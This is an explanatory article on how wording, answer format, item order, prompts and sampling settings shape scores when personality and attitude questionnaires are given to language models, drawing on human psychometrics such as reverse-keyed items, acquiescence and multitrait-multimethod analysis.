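# Wording, response format and order effects in personality and attitude questionnaires given to language models

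## How a trait questionnaire works and how a language model answers one

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about oneself. The respondent marks how well each statement fits, and a scoring rule turns the marks into numbers for a few traits, which are lasting dispositions such as extraversion. Psychologists have refined these questionnaires on people for decades. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and reported the scores as the models' personality. They have done the same with questionnaires about values, morals and politics.

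The Big Five Inventory (BFI), one of the standard questionnaires, includes the statements "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable" and "I see myself as someone who is reserved". If a model answers "agree" to both, the usual scoring rule gives it an extraversion score of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as a person who answers "neither agree nor disagree" to both. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a similar questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the models often agreed with opposite statements about extraversion. One such pair of answers could be accurate, since plenty of people are sociable at work and reserved at parties. But the same pattern over dozens of items suggests that something other than extraversion is producing the answers.

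A company choosing a model for customer service would want these scores to learn how the model tends to come across. Safety evaluators want to know whether a model leans towards risky or harmful choices, and some social scientists hope to use models in place of human survey respondents. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that these uses all depend on the score describing something stable in the model, which would show up again under different items or a different task.

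In people, part of the correlation between answers comes from the questionnaire's wording, answer options and order. Psychologists call that part a method effect. One question is whether language models show the same method effects. A more basic question is whether a language model stays roughly the same from one statement to the next, which a questionnaire requires of its respondent.

### Building and scoring a scale

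Each statement in a questionnaire is an item, and the items for one trait form a scale. BFI respondents answer every item with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An item is forward-keyed if agreeing with it indicates more of the trait, and reverse-keyed if agreeing indicates less. The scoring key in PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol*, part of a public catalogue of research measures, has eight items for extraversion. Five are forward-keyed, including "is talkative" and "is outgoing, sociable". The three reverse-keyed items are "is reserved", "tends to be quiet" and "is sometimes shy, inhibited".

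Before averaging, the scorer recodes the reverse-keyed items by subtracting each answer from 6, so that 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2 and 3 stays where it is. For a scale of $k$ items with raw answers $x$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\left[\sum_{\text{forward}} x + \sum_{\text{reverse}} (6 - x)\right]$$

If someone gives 4 to the five forward-keyed extraversion items and 2 to the three reverse-keyed ones, the 2s become 4s when reversed and the score is (20 + 12)/8 = 4, which is fairly extraverted. Some questionnaires use the sum instead of the mean, which changes only the units.

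Recoding can make identical answers look like a personality profile, which matters a good deal for language models. A respondent who picks 5 every time without reading scores (25 + 3)/8 = 3.5 on BFI extraversion. The same habit yields 4.2 on BFI openness, which has eight forward-keyed items and only two reverse-keyed ones. These scores suggest someone imaginative and mildly sociable, but they come entirely from the mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

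If a scale has equal numbers of normally scored and reverse-scored items, each answered from 1 to 5, a respondent who repeats one option throughout scores exactly 3. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits, so a constant answer can pass for a typical person. Of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, five returned the same number for all 300 items of a questionnaire. Four of these were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the fifth had 30 billion.

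### The Big Five and three questionnaires

Most work on personality in language models uses the Big Five, which describes human personality using five broad traits. Extraversion covers sociability, energy and assertiveness. Agreeableness covers kindness, trust and cooperation, and conscientiousness covers diligence and order. People high in neuroticism worry easily and have changeable moods. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and an interest in the arts.

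The BFI dates from 1991, measures these traits with 44 short phrases, and takes a person five to ten minutes to complete. Soto and John (2017) revised it in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. The BFI-2 has 60 items and splits the five traits into 15 narrower ones, called facets. It also balances forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items on every scale, so that a habit of agreeing with everything cancels out of the score. Soto and John renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness", though the older names remain common in work on language models.

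The longest of the three is the IPIP-NEO-300, which draws on the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection of items. It has 60 items per trait, divided into six facets of ten. The respondent rates how accurately each item describes them. Under IPIP's scoring instructions, answers score from 1 for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate", and the numbers are reversed for reverse-keyed items. Its scales have nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Neuroticism, for example, has 33 forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", and 27 reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool".

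### From answers to traits

Researchers can't observe extraversion directly, so much of the evidence that a scale measures it comes from correlations between items, which show how answers to different items vary together across respondents. A correlation ranges from −1 to +1. People who strongly agree that they are talkative also tend to agree that they are outgoing (a positive correlation) and to disagree that they are quiet (a negative one). Researchers can't calculate these correlations from a single completed questionnaire or from a hundred identical ones, because the answers must differ between respondents.

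Internal consistency is the strength of the correlations among the items of one scale, after recoding. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic and assertive, the extraversion scale has high internal consistency. Researchers often summarise it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation when the number of items is fixed. A high alpha shows that answers to the items are correlated, but it doesn't show why. The respondents may differ in extraversion, or, if most of the items are forward-keyed, some respondents may agree with nearly everything and others with very little.

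Factor structure concerns the whole questionnaire at once. It is the small set of unobserved variables, or factors, that a statistical model infers from all the correlations among items. Human answers to the BFI-2, for instance, sort largely into five groups of items, one for each trait. In the simplest case, with one factor, the model for each item is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

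Here $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$ and $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the trait. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for the item, and $\varepsilon_i$ collects everything else that affects the answer. The factor loading $\lambda_i$, the number of most interest, is how much the answer shifts when the trait rises by one unit. "Is talkative" should have a large positive loading on extraversion, "tends to be quiet" a large negative one before recoding, and both should load close to zero on the other four traits. In the BFI, this pattern is partly by design. Soto and John recount that its developers started from adjectives that expert judges had tied to only one Big Five trait.

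Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire relates answers to traits in the same way in two groups. In symbols, with $F$ for the distribution of answers and $g$ for the group:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

At a given level of the trait, knowing a person's group should not help predict their answers. Two equally extraverted people, one from Boston and one from San Francisco, should be equally likely to agree strongly with "is talkative". If San Franciscans agreed more readily at the same level of extraversion, the two cities' average scores could differ because of how people answer, even if their residents were equally extraverted.

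Researchers disagree about how much this condition should count against scores from language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues hold that without it the scores lack the meaning they have for humans. A questionnaire's developers choose its items and estimate its loadings on a defined human population, and the scoring rule will produce a number for a model whether or not those loadings carry over. They compare this to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a value even though there is no pulse. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), is more permissive. It uses "personality" to mean systematic patterns in a model's output and makes no claim about a psychological state behind them. This avoids the question of whether a model really has a personality, but checks are still needed because a pattern that disappears when the items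 are reworded is of little use to anyone choosing or testing a model.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ye and colleagues write this as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\, \theta)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which training has set and which stay fixed while it answers. The text that the model can draw on is its context window. It holds the instructions, the question and whatever the model has already written in the same conversation.

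To give a model a questionnaire, a researcher has to write it out as text. This text usually starts with a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation. The system prompt for the BFI in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) opens with "You are a participant in a personality research study", lists the five options with their labels, requires a fixed data format for the reply and ends with "Do not mention being an AI". In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) added an introductory phrase and a list of options to each item, and varied both. Some of their prompts numbered the options from 1 to 5 and others lettered them from A to E. All of this text is part of $x_{<t}$, so any of it can shift the probabilities, including words that have nothing to do with the trait.

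Suppose a model is given the item "is outgoing, sociable" and the list of options, and it assigns the tokens "1" to "5" the invented probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.15. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, gives the answer 4. Sampling at random from these probabilities gives a 4 60% of the time and another answer otherwise.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature $T$, each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of a 4 to about 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.39. Temperature zero is equivalent to greedy decoding, and Meyer and colleagues used it to keep sampling noise out of their results. Raising the temperature does not easily produce the differences between respondents that correlations require. Sühr and colleagues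 tried higher settings on the BFI-2, without giving the models descriptions of people to imitate, and the answers still varied too little for a factor analysis.

The researcher also has to decide what to record as the answer. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for running questionnaires on models, covers three approaches. The first is to read the answer from the model's probabilities. Serapio-García and colleagues did this by ranking the response options and taking the most likely one. The second is to restrict what the model can write. Meyer and colleagues did this for models with public weights, using a program that allows only valid options. The third is to let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards.

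These approaches can give different answers for the same model and item. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes how reading only the first token can fail. A reply may open with "I believe", which matches no option, or with "A" as an article, as in "A possible answer could be C", so the scorer records A instead of C. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the first-token choice of a small Llama 2 chat model differed from its written answer in 51.4% of cases on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Llama 2 is old, so this figure should not be applied to current models, but a study that reads first tokens still has to show that they match what the model would have written.

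Nearly all the models in this research are instruction-tuned. A base model has only learned to continue text, mostly from websites, books and articles, and might well continue a questionnaire item with another item. Developers then train it on example replies and human feedback to follow instructions and behave like an assistant, and many deliberately give it a character at this stage. An instruction-tuned model that agrees it "is helpful and unselfish with others" may be giving an answer that its training made more likely. That alone does not make the answer an artefact. A disposition that developers instilled on purpose is still a disposition, provided it also appears when the item has the opposite wording and when the model has actual work to do.

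Finally, researchers can present the items in separate conversations or in the same one. In a fresh context, each item starts a new conversation, so the answers to a 300-item questionnaire have only the model's parameters and the repeated instructions in common. Meyer and colleagues did this in their main condition. In a shared context, the earlier items and answers are part of the input for each new answer. The BFI prompt in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* creates a shared context by requiring all the ratings in a single reply. A model that has just written 5 for "is outgoing, sociable" can adjust its answer to "is reserved" to fit, making the two answers consistent even if the 5 was arbitrary.

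## How wording, format and order create correlations in human answers

Two answers can be correlated because they reflect the same trait or because the respondent gave both in the same way. To tell these apart, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. The design needs at least two traits and two methods. With a single method, the data can't show whether a high correlation between two scores comes from related traits or from the shared method.

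### A small multitrait-multimethod matrix

One matrix in Campbell and Fiske's paper comes from a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, with verbal and pictorial questions on each subject. The same reasoning applies to personality traits. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how well two measurements of the same thing by the same method agree.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
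|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

Scores that differ in both subject and question type correlate at 0.49 and 0.45, an average of 0.47. The average correlation is 0.56 for scores on the same subject with different question types, and about 0.64 for scores on different subjects with the same question type. So sharing a question type raises the correlation by about 0.17 here, and sharing a subject raises it by only 0.09. Someone who had only the verbal questions would find a correlation of 0.63 between mechanical and electrical knowledge, and might conclude that they are nearly the same thing.

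Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for a valid measure. First, scores for one trait should correlate clearly across methods. Second, those correlations should be higher than correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should be higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. The knowledge test meets the first two requirements and fails the third, which Campbell and Fiske thought was probably typical. In an older study of schoolchildren that they reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

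The 0.47 correlation is harder to interpret. Mechanical and electrical knowledge may really go together, perhaps because people learn both in a workshop. But the correlation may also arise because the verbal and pictorial questions were both multiple choice, or because some people take more care over any test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that its meaning would stay unclear until someone used methods that differ more. The same problem arises with two personality questionnaires that both ask for agreement on a five-point scale, because their methods are nearly the same.

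Whether something counts as trait or method also depends on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree is unwanted in an extraversion score but is the trait of interest to someone studying agreement. Common-method variance is the variation that scores share because of how they were obtained.

### A factor made of reverse-keyed items

Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can act as two methods within one questionnaire. Once the reverse-keyed items are recoded, all the items of a scale should form one factor, but the reverse-keyed items often form a second. Researchers have been tempted to label this second factor as a psychological construct.

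Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, showed how few careless respondents it takes to produce such a factor. Their careless respondent reads a few items, works out what the questionnaire is about and then gives the same kind of answer to the rest. They simulated 400 respondents from each of three real sets of correlations among 30 items, reversed 4, 8 or 12 of the items, and made 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the respondents careless.

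At 5% the reversed items clustered somewhat, though probably not enough for an investigator to notice. At 10% the first factor typically consisted of reversed items, and at 15% and 20% every reversed item loaded on it. The results were similar for all three sets of correlations.

A short calculation shows why so few are enough. Attentive respondents in the simulation averaged 5 on a seven-point scale after recoding. On the reversed items, careless respondents averaged 3 after recoding, because the scorer had turned round answers that already pointed the wrong way. When a share $p$ of respondents sits $d$ points away from the rest on a whole group of items, the covariance between any two of those items rises by

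$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

With $p = 0.10$ and $d = 2$ this comes to 0.36. The items had a standard deviation of 1.2, so two reversed items that were otherwise unrelated would now correlate at about 0.20. The gap $d$ exists only because the average answer is off the midpoint. On a questionnaire where the average answer is neutral, $d$ would be zero, but careless respondents would still weaken the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

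Schmitt and Stults said they had shown only what could happen, but later evidence suggests that people do give enough inconsistent answers for it to happen. *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items* (2008) reports four experiments and an analysis of published data, in which respondents chose the same side of the scale for an item and its reversal about 20% of the time, twice the level that caused problems in simulations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a simulated careless respondent ignores the direction of every item, while a real one may slip only once or twice.

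The longest dispute over such a factor concerns the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, ten statements that Morris Rosenberg published in 1965 to measure one trait. Half are worded positively and half negatively. Factor analyses often find two factors, one for each kind of wording. Some researchers took these to be separate parts of self-esteem, such as positive self-worth and self-deprecation, and others attributed them to the wording.

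If positively and negatively worded items measure two different traits, those traits should relate differently to measures outside the questionnaire. Carmines and Zeller tested this in 1979 with 16 outside measures and found no significant differences between the two factors, according to *Longitudinal Tests of Competing Factor Structures for the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* (Marsh, Scalas and Nagengast, 2010). In *Positive and Negative Global Self-Esteem*, Marsh (1996) compared one-factor and two-factor models on a large American survey of students and found that the answers fitted a single main factor, plus method effects tied to the negative items.

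Marsh and colleagues then tested eight statistical models on data from American boys who had answered a version of the scale four times between tenth grade and the year after high school. The first round included 2,213 boys. A model with a single factor and no wording effects fitted badly, scoring between 0.70 and 0.75 on an index where 0.90 is usually the minimum for an acceptable fit. A model with two separate self-esteem factors scored between 0.94 and 0.96, and one with a single self-esteem factor plus a method factor for each direction of wording scored between 0.96 and 0.97.

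The gaps were too small for any single round to settle the choice. The four rounds together favoured one trait plus method factors. The method factors were stable from round to round, which rules out momentary slips as the whole explanation. That stability is weaker evidence against the two-trait view, because a second trait would be stable too. The comparison with outside measures is better evidence on that question, and it favours one trait. A meta-analysis, *Factor Structures of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, also recommends treating the scale as one factor unless someone shows that the two kinds of item measure different things, although the studies it combined generally showed the two-factor pattern.

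### Why people answer reversed items inconsistently

Carelessness is one of three explanations that van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) distinguished in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, a study of a fatigue questionnaire. An acquiescent respondent understands each item but leans towards agreeing. An inattentive respondent misses a "not", or fails to notice that an item is worded in the opposite direction from the previous one. A confused respondent notices the reversal but works out the wrong answer, which happens easily when the accurate answer is to disagree with a negative statement.

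A fourth explanation is that respondents may not see an item and its supposed reversal as opposites, so they can give the same answer to both without error. *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys* (Weijters and Baumgartner, 2012) discusses this problem in its review of research on reversed items. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (Elek, Cígler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with body height. People of average height can truthfully reject both "I am tall" and "I am short". Most pairs of adjectives in personality questionnaires are more like "tall" and "short" than "alive" and "dead", which have no middle ground.

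The table below extends the height example to the other explanations.

| Respondent | "I am tall" | "I am short" | "I am not tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, accurate | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Average, accurate | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Short, accurate | disagree | agree | agree |
| Tall or short, agrees with everything | agree | agree | agree |
| Tall, repeats the first answer | agree | agree | agree |
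| Short, repeats the first answer | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| Tall, misses the "not" | agree | disagree | agree |

If a questionnaire asks about "tall" before "short", a tall person who agrees with everything gives the same answers as one who repeats their first answer. The two habits produce different answers only in short respondents, so a researcher needs respondents at both ends of the trait. Agreeing with both "tall" and "short" is always a contradiction, but rejecting both may not be, so counting every such rejection as an error would overstate how inconsistent people are.

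Average-height respondents can also produce a false second factor. The usual factor model assumes that each step up in height raises agreement with "I am tall" and lowers agreement with "I am short" by a fixed amount. But as height increases, agreement with "I am short" falls off before agreement with "I am tall" begins to rise, and the model treats the mismatch as a second dimension. Elek and colleagues report that models without this assumption reduce the problem considerably. They acknowledge that much of the rest of their linguistic account still lacks direct evidence.

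#### The case against reverse wording

Van Sonderen and colleagues think questionnaires would be better without reversed items. They analysed how 700 Dutch patients with inflammatory bowel disease answered a 20-item questionnaire in which ten items describe fatigue and ten describe fitness. If reversing items did no harm, two items with nearly the same content but opposite directions should correlate more strongly (after recoding) than two items with the same direction but less similar content.

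The item "I can keep my thoughts on it", where "it" is whatever one is doing, correlated more strongly with "I can concentrate well" (0.78) than with its near-opposite, "My thoughts easily wander" (0.61). Across the questionnaire, correlations averaged 0.63 for the ten pairs matched on content, 0.65 for the ten matched on direction of wording, and just under 0.59 for pairs matched on neither. Cronbach's alpha was 0.91 for the ten fatigue items and 0.95 for all twenty items, although halving a scale normally lowers alpha by more than that.

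They also argue that reversed items cannot stop acquiescent people from agreeing and only pull their totals towards the middle. On a tiredness questionnaire, this corrects the score of someone who is rested but distorts the score of someone who is tired.

The correlations are weaker support for this case than they seem. Items worded in one direction would also correlate more strongly if some patients simply agreed more than others, so the scale may look cleaner only because the bias is hidden. The study did not measure fatigue separately, which could have settled the matter. Elek and colleagues similarly argue that removing reversed items hides the effect of wording but leaves it in the scores. Weijters and Baumgartner also favour keeping reversed items, with care, because they help control acquiescence, interrupt automatic answering and cover more of the trait. *Psychological, psychiatric,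 and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for developing questionnaires, advises using them sparingly and warns that the risk of confusion is greatest with a simple "not".

The fatigue data give researchers studying language models a useful example of ordinary human inconsistency. The item pairs with matching content but opposite directions still correlated at between 0.38 and 0.76 after recoding. Reversing the wording made answers somewhat less consistent, but people who called themselves tired still tended to deny being fit.

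### Separating acquiescence from the trait

If a questionnaire has items in both directions, a statistical model can estimate acquiescence and the trait together. The random-intercept factor model adds one term to the one-factor model. For person $p$ and item $i$, using answers before recoding, so that reverse-keyed items have negative loadings,

$$x_{pi} = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi_p + a_p + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

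The new term $a_p$ is this person's tendency to agree, and it has the same weight in every item. The name refers to the baseline, $\alpha_i + a_p$, which now differs between people. Soto and John use the same idea in their work on the BFI-2, as an acquiescence factor on which all items have equal loadings.

Suppose the trait has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to acquiescence. The covariance between two items is then

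$$\operatorname{cov}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i\lambda_j + \sigma_a^2$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of $a_p$. Take loadings of 0.7 and −0.7, an acquiescence variance of 0.10 and items with a total variance of 1. Two forward-keyed items correlate at 0.49 + 0.10 = 0.59. A forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item correlate at −0.49 + 0.10 = −0.39, which recoding turns into 0.39. A plain factor analysis would find two clusters of items, though the example contains only one trait. In this model, acquiescence strengthens correlations between items with the same key and weakens those between items with opposite keys, and that is the pattern to look for in any respondent, human or not.

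Balancing a scale removes acquiescence from the score but not from these correlations. With $n_f$ forward-keyed and $n_r$ reverse-keyed items, a person's lean shifts the scale score by

$$\frac{n_f - n_r}{n_f + n_r}\,a_p$$

On the original BFI, which is not balanced, acquiescence adds $0.25\,a_p$ to person $p$'s extraversion score and $0.6\,a_p$ to their openness score, so the two traits look more closely related than they are. This is an example of common-method variance.

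The model can't distinguish $a_p$ from the trait if all the items point the same way and have equal loadings. It also assumes that acquiescence affects every item equally, which doesn't fit a respondent who misses only the negations. Researchers can give the negative items their own method factor, as Marsh and colleagues did, or let the unexplained parts of similarly worded items correlate. The second approach can fail even when the model is correct for the data. When Marsh and colleagues allowed such correlations among both the positive and the negative items in a correct model, only 324 of 500 simulated datasets gave a usable solution.

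Finding a method factor does not establish what caused it. Elek and colleagues stress that the factor captures whatever variation the rest of the model fails to explain, which may include logical answers from people in the middle of the scale. Researchers need further evidence to call it acquiescence, such as people agreeing with two contradictory statements.

### The order of options and items

In two studies of human personality tests, changing the order of the answers or the questions made little difference. Rammstedt and Krebs (2007), in *Does Response Scale Format Affect the Answering of Personality Scales?*, had the same people answer Big Five items on differently arranged answer scales, and the effects were mostly small. Schell and Oswald (2013), in *Item Grouping and Item Randomization in Personality Measurement*, compared keeping each trait's items together with mixing them, and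 found little difference in how the questionnaire measured the traits.

Order can still affect human answers to other kinds of question. In a well-known American poll, more people called Bill Clinton honest if they had first answered the same question about Al Gore. But such a shift does not necessarily create correlations. If a new order raised everyone's answer to an item by half a point, the item's average would rise but every correlation would stay the same. Correlations change only when the order affects some respondents more than others.

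Time pressure appears to matter more. Schmitt and Stults cite a 1967 experiment that varied how quickly people had to answer personality items. Under pressure, the largest factor almost completely separated the items keyed "true" from those keyed "false". With more time, the acquiescence factor was only the sixth largest, and the content factors were easier to find. The size of the acquiescence factor can therefore depend on testing conditions as well as on stable response styles like those in the self-esteem data.

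### How much of a correlation comes from the method

Some psychologists think concerns about common-method variance are exaggerated. Paul Spector made the best-known case in *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006). He argued that if using one questionnaire for everything inflated all the correlations, all the scores from that questionnaire would correlate at least moderately, but many hardly correlate at all.

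In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, people completed a personality inventory and also rated themselves directly on the same five traits. The inventory showed a strong method factor and the self-ratings showed almost none, although both were self-reports. Campbell and Fiske attributed some of the difference to the inventory's scoring, which counted the same item towards several scales. Scales that share items will correlate whatever the respondents are like. Scoring each item on only one scale removes this source of correlation.

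A correlation near zero does not prove that the method had no effect. Campbell and Fiske point out that a negative relation between two traits and a positive relation between the methods can cancel out. Acquiescence can also raise or lower a correlation, depending on how the items are keyed. Spector's argument works well against the idea that self-report inflates every correlation by some fixed amount, but to show that a particular correlation is free of method effects, a researcher still has to measure the traits in a second way.

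The second way of measuring a trait also has to differ enough from the first. Campbell and Fiske's best personality data came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Even for the traits with the strongest evidence of validity, such as assertiveness and talkativeness, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only 0.31 to 0.46. Campbell and Fiske considered this typical of the best psychology could then offer.

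## Deciding what counts as a respondent

Campbell and Fiske could calculate correlations because their 124 trainee psychologists differed from one another. A researcher who wants to do the same for a language model has to decide what counts as a respondent. The respondents could be different models, one model under different persona prompts (instructions to answer as a described person), one model under different wordings of the prompt, or repeated samples from one model with one prompt. Each option gives a table with a row per respondent and a column per item. The researcher can calculate correlations from any of these tables, but the meaning of a correlation of 0.6 depends on what the rows represent.

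### Where a correlation can come from

Call everything that stays fixed while a model works through one questionnaire the setting, $S$. It includes the model, the persona, the instructions and the temperature. If $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the answers to two items, the law of total covariance splits their covariance (the correlation before division by the two standard deviations) into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j \mid S)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid S],\ \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid S]\big)$$

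The within-setting part is the covariance between the two items among questionnaires completed in the same setting, averaged over settings. The between-setting part is the covariance of the two items' average answers across settings. The law holds because, within a setting, the average of the product $X_iX_j$ equals the covariance plus $\mu_i(S)\,\mu_j(S)$, where $\mu_i(S)$ is the average answer to item $i$ in setting $S$. Averaging this over settings and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[X_i]\,\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ leaves the two parts.

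If the researcher asks every item in a fresh context, the answer to "is outgoing, sociable" is drawn from probabilities that depend only on the setting and that item. The answer to "tends to be quiet" is drawn separately, so within any setting the two answers are independent and their covariance is zero. If the researcher also uses only one model and one prompt, there is only one setting, so the between-setting covariance is zero too. Repeating the questionnaire a thousand times doesn't change this. Any real correlation has to come from something the researcher varied or from earlier answers in a shared context.

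The table below works this out for two items with invented answers. Where a cell has two numbers, the model is equally likely to give either.

| Design | "is outgoing, sociable" | "tends to be quiet" | Within-setting covariance | Between-setting covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, fresh contexts | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two personas, fresh contexts | sociable persona: 4 or 5; shy persona: 1 or 2 | sociable persona: 1 or 2; shy persona: 4 or 5 | 0 | −2.25 | −0.9 |
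| Two prompt wordings, fresh contexts | wording A: 3 or 4; wording B: 4 or 5 | wording A: 3 or 4; wording B: 4 or 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One prompt, shared context | 3 or 4 | 3 after a 3; 2 after a 4 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |

The sociable persona's average answers to the two items are 4.5 and 1.5, and the shy persona's are 1.5 and 4.5. Each average is 1.5 points from the overall mean of 3, so the between-persona covariance is 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.25. Each item has a variance of 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, so the correlation is −2.25 / 2.5 = −0.9.

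On a human questionnaire, a correlation of −0.9 would be very strong evidence that the two items measure one trait. Here it mostly reflects how different the two personas are. If the researcher wrote milder personas, with average answers of 3.5 and 2.5, the same model's answers to the same items would correlate at −0.5. The two prompt wordings produce a positive correlation, as acquiescence would. In the shared context, a perfect correlation arises from the model's random first answer, since the runs are identical until then.

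The same law applies to human samples, where each person is a setting and most of the covariance lies between persons, so between-setting covariance is not suspect in itself. But researchers don't write the people they survey. Someone who has been shy since childhood answers every item with that same history, which also affects how they behave at parties and in job interviews. With a single language model, the same parameters produce every row of the table, and only the text around the item changes.

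Even when a model's answers to different items are drawn independently, the estimated correlations between items scatter around zero. With 100 repeated questionnaires, their standard deviation is about 0.1. The 60 items of the BFI-2 form 1,770 pairs, so four or five pairs would have correlations above 0.3 in size by chance. A factor analysis will extract factors from such data if the analyst requests them. A script can also make the answers dependent if it resets the random number generator to the same seed before every item, because the draws for different items can then be correlated.

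### Repeated samples and the missing variance

The easiest way to get many respondents is to sample the same model repeatedly. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) defines a model's personality as a distribution over repeated runs, with a mean and a variance. Its example is ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model whose extraversion scores on the BFI-2 fluctuated around a central value.

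The mean is a sensible summary of how a model answers under one prompt, and it reflects more than the single most likely answer. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate words on scales such as arousal and concreteness. Averages over repeated samples correlated slightly more strongly with human ratings than greedily decoded answers did, by 0.032. The variance is harder to treat as a property of the model, because the researcher sets the temperature and can reduce the variance to zero. Neither the mean nor the variance shows whether two items belong together.

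When Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, most items got the same answer every time. Correlations for those items are undefined, because their variance is zero and the calculation would divide by it.

A higher temperature would not have made the analysis in fresh contexts usable. It would have increased the variance of each item but left the covariance between items at zero, so the correlations would have been zero instead of undefined.

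Sühr and colleagues got their variation in two other ways. In one, they put one of 100 personas in the system prompt, each a few short statements about a fictional person, such as a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga every day. In the other, they used no personas, fixed the answer to the first item at one of the five options, and asked the remaining 59 items in the same context. Each method produced 100 completed questionnaires per model, enough to attempt a factor analysis, but neither set reproduced the human five-factor pattern.

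With personas in fresh contexts, all the covariance lies between personas, so it shows how the model's answers change with the person described. Fixing the first answer shows how consistently the model continues from an arbitrary start within a conversation. Neither method shows how GPT-4 differs from other models.

The way researchers score missing answers can create covariance between items. Sühr and colleagues scored every non-response as 3, the midpoint of the scale. If a model refused more often under some personas than others, several items would receive the midpoint score together for those personas, and the items would correlate for that reason alone.

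### Different wordings of one prompt

When the rows are different wordings of the same prompt, a correlation between two items shows whether their answers shift together as the wording changes. If a new instruction raises the answers to every item, all the items will correlate positively before reverse-keyed items are recoded, including items for unrelated traits. Such data can reveal method effects and how far a score depends on one phrasing, but not whether models differ in a trait, because every row comes from the same model.

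In a closely related design, *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (Yuan, 2026) varied the order of the questions in a 50-item IPIP questionnaire. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered it as simulated Americans and Chinese-Americans. Yuan compared two ways of describing each completed questionnaire: the usual Big Five scores and a matrix of correlations calculated within that single questionnaire.

Randomising the order reduced performance on Yuan's measure by 21% for the Big Five scores, and by 42% for the correlation matrices when the questionnaires had mismatched orders. When the questionnaires shared an order, the matrices recovered to 84%, better than the 76% for the scores. Yuan concludes that the average scores are robust to how the questions are presented, but the correlations depend on it.

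A 21% drop is large for something described as robust, so the contrast is a matter of degree. The correlations are also unusual because only the items vary within a single questionnaire, not the respondent. A matrix that pairs answers by their position in the questionnaire would change with the order even if every answer stayed the same. Before attributing the drop to the model, a researcher would need to rearrange a set of finished answers and see how much the matrix changes. The study covers only one model and two kinds of persona, so it is best read as a warning that similar average scores don't guarantee similar correlations.

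### One model under many personas

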